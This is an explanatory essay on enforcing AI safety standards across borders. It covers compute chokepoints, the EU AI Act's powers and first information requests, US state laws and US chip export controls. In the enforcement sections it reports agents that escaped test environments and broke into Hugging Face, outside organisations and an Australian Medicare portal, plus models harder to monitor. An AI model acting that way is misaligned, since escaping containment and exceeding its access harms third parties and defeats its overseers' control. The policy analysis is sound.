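# Enforcing AI safety standards across borders: computing hardware as a lever, and what nuclear, aviation and financial regimes show

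## What enforcing an AI safety standard abroad requires, and why computing hardware matters

An AI safety standard is a rule on how a developer tests, secures, releases or reports on an AI model, precise enough that an outsider can judge whether the developer has complied. Most such rules are aimed at frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Only tens of organisations build these models, mostly in the United States and China, but people all over the world use them and would suffer if one caused serious harm. When a government wants a frontier model tested before release, the company, its engineers and its computers are often all in another country.

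One proposal is to enforce standards through compute, meaning the computing power used to train or run AI models, and the chips that supply it. Very few firms can make these chips, so whoever controls those firms can put pressure on developers abroad by withholding them. However, examining a chip does not show whether anyone tested the model that ran on it, or whether that model is safe.

### What a standard asks, and what it takes to enforce one

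These rules mostly impose four kinds of duty on developers. A developer must test its model for dangerous capabilities. It must protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. It must report serious incidents. It may release the model only under certain conditions, such as protections against misuse and monitoring after launch. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar list and adds training methods that restrict dangerous capabilities.

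Lawmakers have often used a compute threshold to decide which models carry these duties. The threshold is the amount of training compute above which the duties apply. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required reporting above 10^26 FLOP, until a later order revoked it in January 2025.

Setting a standard, verifying it and enforcing it are separate jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that every future frontier model must go through specified tests of how far it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looks unmanageable, the developer must deal with it before any large-scale release. Setting this standard means choosing the tests and the level of risk that counts as too high. Verification means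 checking whether a party has done what it claims or what the rule requires. Here, that means confirming that the developer ran the tests on the model it sells and reported the true scores. Enforcement means detecting a breach and imposing a penalty large enough to change behaviour.

Most of the effort so far has gone into setting standards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking whether the figures were right or whether a developer had left out a training run. Regulators therefore depend on developers' reports even to determine which models a rule covers.

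### Why borders make this hard

A state has police powers only in its own territory. Its inspectors cannot enter a data centre in another country, and its courts cannot seize what is inside. It can pass an extraterritorial rule, a law that applies to conduct in another country, but the rule has force only if the foreign company has something to lose. Usually this is market access, the permission to sell in the state's territory, which the state can withdraw from companies that break its rules. A company with no customers, staff or assets in the state can ignore the law.

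Models also cross borders more easily than almost any other dangerous product. A developer can offer one as an online service from machines on another continent, or the model can travel as a file. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run it and no authority can recall it. The US government faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

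Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may be ineffective even inside the state that adopts it, because products and accidents both come in from outside. Developers and data centres can also move abroad. Developers often don't need to, because remote access lets them rent chips in another country's data centre and use them over a network, without importing them. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one cloud provider can split the work among several others, or among several jurisdictions.

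### The argument for compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early statement of the case for hardware. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argue that compute matters more than other inputs to frontier models and that governments can control it. They credit Tim Hwang with being among the first to see this, in 2018.

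The case for compute's importance rests on how AI has developed. From 2010, the compute used for notable AI models doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Developers paid for that growth because more compute kept producing more capable models. The further claim that governments can control compute rests on four properties.

Compute is detectable because a large cluster holds tens of thousands of chips in an industrial building that can be as big as several football fields, has its own power supply and cooling, and requires permits. Only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

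Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Two people cannot use the same computing power at the same moment, whereas a published paper or dataset costs almost nothing to copy and nobody can take it back.

An inspector can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up how many operations a second each one performs, but has no comparable way to measure talent.

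Finally, a handful of suppliers make the hardware. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and rate no other input high on any of them. A finished model rates low on both detectability and quantifiability, which is much of the reason for regulating its inputs.

The authors claimed that compute could help with three things: seeing who is building what, steering who gets to build, and responding to violations. They disagreed about which uses of this power, if any, would be desirable, and warned that it could threaten privacy and concentrate too much control in a few hands. Responding to violations depends on seeing them, because a court can punish a breach only if it knows that one occurred.

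### From the lithography machine to the data centre

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that controlling them means controlling the later stages. The supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints.

The chain begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. The technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a chipmaker could produce high-end chips without it, but much less efficiently.

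The next step is fabrication, which happens mostly in foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure comes from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), which covers all contract chipmaking, so it probably understates TSMC's share of AI chip production. In 2020 the company had about 90% of the foundry market for the more advanced processes. It does have rivals at the leading edge. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung brought devices from the newest generation, known as 2nm, to market before TSMC, though those devices were a laptop processor and a phone processor, not AI chips.

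An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory. *AI chip components documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes it as stacks of memory that sit beside the processor in the same package and feed it data. Three companies, none of them Chinese, supply practically all of it. The ranking among these three shifts quickly. In Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), Samsung's share more than doubles in a year, mainly at the expense of SK Hynix.

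American companies design most of the chips. Nvidia is the leading designer and has other companies manufacture its chips. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres.

The chain ends with the owners of the data centres, who use the chips themselves or rent them out. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute.

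| Stage | Leading companies and shares | Home | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, sole maker | Netherlands | Sastry and colleagues |
| Foundries, all chips (Q2 2026) | TSMC 72.5%; Samsung 5.9%; SMIC 5.4% | Taiwan; South Korea; China | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory (Q2 2026) | SK Hynix 50%; Samsung 33%; Micron 18% | South Korea; South Korea; US | Counterpoint Research |
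| AI chip design (share of total compute) | Nvidia over 60%; Google and Amazon much of the rest | US | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of AI compute (end of 2025) | Five largest US owners 71% | US | Epoch AI |

Most of the world's AI compute is American, but estimates of China's share depend on what they count. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises customs and production records, which suggest that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. An older study of large clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put China's share at 15% and the United States' at about 75%.

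No country has the whole supply chain, however. The machines come from the Netherlands, the main factories are in Taiwan, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. A policy that depends on the chain therefore needs several governments to cooperate, or one government that can make the others' companies comply. The usual tool is an export control, which requires a government licence to export or re-export certain goods or technology. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had all placed such controls on sales to China by 2023.

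### How many chips a large training run takes

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 US order. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second is roughly Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that this one achieves 40% of its rated speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The job then takes

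10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

At 86,400 seconds a day, this comes to about 2.9 million chip-days, which is nearly 8,000 years on one chip or about 96 days on a cluster of 30,000.

The power that a large training run needs makes it harder to hide. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of an eight-chip server at 10.2 kilowatts, so 30,000 chips would draw about 38 megawatts continuously for three months, before counting networking, storage or cooling. The developer would have to buy the chips from one of a few designers, obtain a grid connection, and get rid of the heat, which infrared sensors can detect from a distance. An owner might put the computers underground or inside another industrial plant, but nobody had shown that this worked for an AI supercomputer when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Splitting the run across ten sites would cut the load at each to under 4 megawatts,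 which is much less conspicuous, but the developer would have to make training work across distant sites.

So a secret facility of this size is hard to build, but a secret run inside a known facility would be easier to hide. The world's stock of AI chips had reached the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and 30,000 is 0.15% of that. The largest data centre known in mid-2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and could finish the run in about four days on the same assumptions. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

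Ansari points out that an inspector cannot tell from power data alone whether a large commercial data centre is training AI or running a climate simulation or a financial model, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but in settings where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. The inspector therefore needs the operator's help or equipment on the premises to identify a training run in such a data centre.

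The threshold itself moves as well, in effect, because algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given capability needs) improves as methods improve.

### Denying chips and enforcing a standard

A supplier can deny chips to a country without knowing what its developers do, so careful laboratories lose as much as reckless ones. Baker and colleagues criticize US export controls on these grounds, saying they restrict harmless uses along with the military ones the US government meant to target. Such a policy can slow a rival, but it gives no one a reason to test a model, because testing does not restore access to chips.

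To enforce a standard by denying chips, a supplier would have to provide them only to those who meet it. The difficulty is finding out who does. Baker and colleagues divide that work into checking the uses of compute that a party declares and making sure there are no others. Knowledge of hardware helps a great deal with undeclared uses, because an inspector can use it to check whether all the known chips are accounted for and whether a hidden cluster exists. Location verification, meaning technical or physical checks that a chip is where its owner says it is, serves this purpose. With declared uses, hardware might one day help to confirm that a model came from the training run its developer described. But an inspector can learn whether the model passed its tests only from the model and the test records. Even a confirmed pass doesn't settle whether the model is safe, because the test may have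 been a poor measure of the danger. Baker and colleagues note that a party can verifiably comply with a technical rule that does nothing to advance the policy goal behind it.

Chip sellers are also limited in how quickly they can penalize a breach. AI chips last for several years, so a seller who discovers a breach after delivery can only refuse the next order. A cloud provider can cut off a customer the same day, which matters because companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power. Google designs and owns its own chips, so no cloud provider can cut it off. Restricting access to chips is a weak way to control a model already in circulation, whoever imposes the restriction, because a single copy runs on perhaps a few dozen chips.

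The state that writes a safety standard may not be the one that controls the chips. The EU has a law in force but comparatively little compute, though it does have ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. A country with neither chips nor chipmaking machines can bargain only with access to its market.

### Five questions

Any regime that tries to bind people outside its territory faces the same difficulties, whether it governs AI models, uranium, airliners or banks. Such regimes can be compared by asking five questions about each.

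1. Who is bound? A rule may fall on developers, on chip sellers, on data-centre owners or on states, and the party that carries the duty is not always the one whose conduct creates the risk.
2. What can an outsider observe? Buildings and chips are visible in a way that test results and stolen weights are not.
3. Who inspects? It may be the regulated company itself, a national authority, a rival's intelligence service or an international body. For nuclear material it is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose accounting, monitoring and inspections go by the name of safeguards.
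4. What does a breach cost? A fine matters little to a company that can leave the market, and the loss of chips matters little to one that has enough of them.
5. What happens when a powerful state refuses? A regime may work well on small countries and on companies that need its market, and still have no answer to a government that makes its own chips, shelters its own developers and declines to let anyone in.

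## The EU AI Act: binding foreign developers through access to a market

The EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt so far to impose safety duties on AI developers in other countries. It binds any company that supplies a model to the European market, wherever the company is based.

### How the Act reaches a foreign company

The amended text of Article 2, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country". Supplying a model free of charge or as an online service counts as placing it on the market. A laboratory in San Francisco that trains a model in Texas and runs it on servers in Iowa comes under the Act once it opens the service to customers in the EU.

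Before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it. Under Article 54, the representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A representative who believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office therefore has a contact and documents within the EU, but little to seize, because the fines fall on the provider.

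The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. This power matters more as models need less compute and the threshold becomes a weaker legal trigger.

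### What providers of the most advanced models must do

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, and to assess and reduce the risks it poses to the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect both the model and the machines that hold it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names the risks, which include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

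These duties are too general for a company to know when it has met them, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a company writes down in advance which risks it will accept and sends the AI Office a report on each model before release. The Code also defines "undue delay" by giving a company five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

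Signing the Code is voluntary. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer was on that list. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. A company that refuses still has to obey Article 55 and must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

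### The powers in force since August 2026

Providers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not punish them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, identifies the article of the Act that grants each new power.

The mildest power is to demand documents and information (Article 91). If a company does not answer, the Commission can repeat the demand and then fine it. If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself (Article 92). This may include access to the source code, and the Office can bring in outside experts. It can then tell the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it (Article 93). A provider that ignores such an instruction risks a further fine.

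Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Because the calculation uses worldwide turnover, a company with few European customers faces the same maximum as one with many and the same turnover, and might prefer to leave the EU market. Leaving would not cancel a fine for an earlier breach, though the Commission might find it harder to collect.

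The AI Office needs skilled staff to use these powers. Before they took effect, Agence Europe put the office's staff at 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and on the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model. The Commission says "technical compliance dialogues" with providers remain the first tool of choice, and the formal powers are for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

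The law also leaves most of the checking to the companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report, including their compute use and test results. The letter comes from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. Article 92 would let the AI Office rerun a dangerous-capability test, but the Commission has not announced any such evaluation.

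### The first requests for information

Accounts of the Commission's first use of these powers differ, partly because they count different things. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, dates the requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission gave the same total on 1 September without naming the companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

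The total of more than 30 companies is a poor measure of safety enforcement. It counts companies that received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an article based on a 26 August interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, because the AI Office had already been in close contact with others. The security questions covered how developers would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release.

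In October Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Act may be harder to enforce against the Chinese companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code and have European customers to lose, while a Chinese developer may earn very little in Europe.

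The questions to the two American companies concern incidents revealed in July. An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools, escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep it away from real systems. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

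By late November the Commission had sent further questions, which Uuk lists. It asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report quoting people who said formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So in its first four months the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers on the two companies, over incidents they had already made public.

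Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. These accounts can both be true if the notice came after the post. Either way, the AI Office depended on OpenAI for the news, because inspecting data centres or counting chips would not have revealed what an agent was doing on someone else's network.

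### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The Commission may lack the power to pursue these incidents because they happened during testing, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also thought it was a stretch to say an escaped agent had been put into service.

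An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exclusion. The official said the Commission would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The disagreement is over whether the exclusion protects only an activity or also its consequences. EU competition law reaches conduct abroad because of its effects in Europe, an approach the Court of Justice accepted in its 2017 Intel judgment. The AI Act, however, ties its duties to supplying a model, and nobody supplied anything to Hugging Face. Scannell's argument seems stronger on the wording about markets and service. The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a planned trial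 of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Act also requires a company to notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty starts before release. According to Stanciuc's summary of the Bloomberg report, the people quoted there thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Acting on that theory would mean regulating the testing phase, which the anonymous official had said the Commission would leave alone. The case would be easier if an agent had been running on a model already on sale in Europe, because the exclusion ends when a model reaches the market.

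If the courts agree with Scannell, a developer could keep its strongest model for its own engineers and have very few obligations to the EU until release. The power to withdraw a model from the market would be no use, because the model would not be for sale. The Commission could still put pressure on the company through its other products, but it would need a breach involving those products or a court willing to read Article 55 broadly.

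### Harm in a country with less leverage

Australia had a similar experience but fewer legal powers. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

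A private hacker who broke into the portal would face Australian criminal law, and perhaps extradition. It is much less clear whom Australia could charge when an agent breaks in unprompted during a company's own work. Australia also had no counterpart to Article 55, because its government had decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws instead of imposing mandatory guardrails on AI. OpenAI sells its products in Australia, so the government could threaten the company's access to that market. But Australia has about 27 million people to the EU's 450 million, so the threat would worry OpenAI less than the same threat from the EU.

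The EU's rules would not have helped much either. A company reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which has no duty to warn a government on the other side of the world, and the breach of a portal in Canberra may not count as an EU concern. The delay of about three months matters because a government that does not know about a breach cannot check what was taken or look for the same weakness elsewhere.

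### The laws of the developers' own jurisdictions

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where a court can summon their executives and order them to hand over records. Californian law is therefore easier to enforce against them than any foreign statute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. It also partly fills the gap in the EU Act by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

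Even so, SB 53 might not have required a report on the Medicare breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model, but only if this causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Unauthorised access to a health portal probably meets neither test when its direct effects are minor. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the breach, it would have had to tell only California, because the law does not require a developer to inform a foreign victim.

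Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits would add to the EU model, which allows the regulator to evaluate a company but doesn't require an evaluation every year. The American fines are small next to the EU's 3% of turnover, but the states may not need fines as large, because a company can stop selling in Europe more easily than it can move its headquarters.

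On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Such a claim avoids the EU's difficulty because a hacking law applies whether or not the model was on the market.

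China mainly regulates the content that models produce for the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not development before public release. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The accompanying technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many about content the state forbids. These rules give Chinese regulators detailed knowledge of domestic models, but they were not designed to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a foreign network.

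The Chinese measures also apply to foreign companies. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. China already runs the filtering system this requires, so it can shut out a service without the company's cooperation. The EU has no such system and relies on companies to obey its orders or pay its fines.

### Do European rules become world rules?

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. Companies follow an EU rule everywhere when the European market is too valuable to leave and a separate European version would cost more than a single version for everyone. The EU can exclude companies that don't comply from its market, much as aviation authorities can bar an unsafe foreign airline from their airspace.

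Some of the duties in Article 55 fit this account well, because a developer that meets them for Europe has largely met them for customers elsewhere. Training a frontier model is enormously expensive, so it would make little sense to train a second one for Europe. If the developer tests the model for its ability to assist with biological weapons, the result also holds for customers in Brazil. Security measures carry over too, since customers everywhere use the same weights.

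Release is different, since a company can easily switch a product off in one region. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU in 2024, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 gave no rights to companies based there. Apple held back its AI features on European iPhones until the spring of 2025. The companies mostly blamed privacy or competition law, and all of this happened before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. The cases prove only that withholding is practical, though they suggest that companies would rather delay a product for a few months than give up Europe permanently.

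The Act's effect on safety practice elsewhere is harder to judge. Several leading developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. When one of these companies applies the Code to all its models, it may be doing roughly what it would have done anyway. The similarity between the Code and SB 53 is also weak evidence of the Act's influence, because both drew on the same company practices.

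Washington has tried to limit the effect. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Regulators in places that depend on imported chips have to take such a threat seriously, even if he never carries it out. The EU has still kept its rules for frontier AI, and has sent its first formal questions to two of America's most prominent AI companies. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, it is also seeking a global agreement, and hopes the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections will make one easier to reach. It has not yet persuaded Trump to support one.

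The EU has also weakened its own position. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. These rules will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, or from August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other EU laws regulate (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The amendments did not postpone the duties for frontier models. But a company that rushed to meet the original deadline for high-risk systems spent money that its slower rivals saved, and it may be less prompt next time.

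### An open-weight model from a company with no business in Europe

The Act is weakest against a developer that publishes a model's weights and sells nothing in Europe. Such a developer may still legally be a provider, because the Act covers models supplied for free and the Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as a way of placing it on the market. The exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk, so the developer of such a model should appoint a representative, assess the risks and answer the AI Office's questions.

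If it does none of this, the Commission can fine it but may find no assets to collect from. Italy's data protection authority faced a similar problem in January 2025, when it questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek under EU privacy law. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

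The Commission has more influence over European companies that use such a model. Under its guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU takes over the duties of the model's provider. This rule stops developers and their customers from using a disclaimer to avoid the Act altogether, but it places the burden on a company that did not train the model and may have no record of how it was trained. A small software company could hardly carry out the risk assessment that Article 55 requires of a frontier laboratory, so it would probably choose another model.

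An order to withdraw the model would achieve even less, because copies users had already downloaded would stay in use. Someone who runs such a copy for purely personal purposes has no duties as a user under the Act.

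## US export controls on AI chips: using the supply chain as a lever

The EU's AI Office has little power over a developer with no business in Europe, but that developer probably wants chips designed by an American company. Since October 2022 the United States has used that dependence to deny China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It can block sales even of chips that are made in Taiwan and never enter the United States. No other government has comparable influence over AI developers abroad. The United States has used this influence mainly to limit China's computing power, and hardly ever to make developers test or secure their models.

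### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. TPP is the number of trillion operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Some weaker chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area also need a licence, because a buyer could wire many of them together.

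The first version of the limit, in October 2022, also took account of how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China a version of its A100 chip with a slower connection and the same processing power. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), removed connection speed from the limit.

The Bureau may review licence applications case by case or announce a "presumption of denial", which means that an application will almost certainly fail. It can switch between these policies without changing the list of controlled goods, and much of the argument since 2025 has been about that switch.

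The Entity List names particular foreign companies and institutions that need a licence for American goods that other customers can buy freely. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has been on it since 2019. In December 2024 the Bureau added 140 entities in a single rule aimed at advanced chipmaking (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*).

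Export controls that covered only goods leaving the United States would achieve little, since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods made abroad if they are made directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. Practically every advanced chip falls under the rule, because chip designers almost everywhere use American design software and advanced factories contain American machines for depositing, etching and measuring layers of material.

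In 2020, the United States applied a version of the rule to Huawei. Huawei designed its own processors and TSMC manufactured them, so no American company was a party to the sale. TSMC still stopped shipping that September, because it could not run its factories without American equipment. Seagate, an American hard drive maker, kept supplying Huawei after its competitors had stopped, and paid a $300 million penalty in 2023.

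The Bureau has since written versions of the rule for AI chips and supercomputers. In December 2024 it added further versions for chipmaking equipment and new controls on high-bandwidth memory, as the law firm Covington explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024). American officials can't search a factory in Taiwan, but they can put its owner on the Entity List, and a modern chip factory would not run for long without American spare parts and technicians.

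### What the allies have done

American law does not reach every chipmaking machine, and using it against allies has drawbacks. If Dutch and Japanese companies filled the orders that American equipment makers had to refuse, China would get its machines and the American companies would lose the sales. Washington could try to stop this with the foreign direct product rule, since ASML's most advanced machines use light sources from San Diego. But using the rule often would give foreign companies a good reason to design American parts out of their products. Washington has therefore preferred to persuade allies to adopt their own controls.

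After American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to export an extreme ultraviolet machine to China lapse in 2019, and the company has never shipped one there. In September 2023 the Netherlands also began requiring licences for the better machines of the previous generation, and widened the requirement a year later. Japan has controlled 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, under a regulation that does not mention China.

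Taiwan at first relied on TSMC to comply with American rules. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its own list of customers for whom exports require a licence. South Korea has done the least on its own. Its memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, have large factories in China and used to hold standing American permission to bring equipment into them. The United States withdrew that permission at the end of 2025, and both companies now need annual American licences to keep those factories up to date.

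The December 2024 rules rewarded the Netherlands and Japan, which had already acted, by exempting their equipment from the new foreign direct product rule. Equipment from South Korea and Taiwan was not exempt.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

By 2024 Chinese companies could not legally buy an H100, but companies in third countries often could, and the US government could not reliably track where the chips went next. In its last week in office, the Biden administration responded by controlling sales to the whole world. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 15 January 2025, let the United States and 18 allies buy almost freely and kept the existing bans on countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country got a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) up to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each quota allowed about 50,000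 H100s, enough for one or two large clusters.

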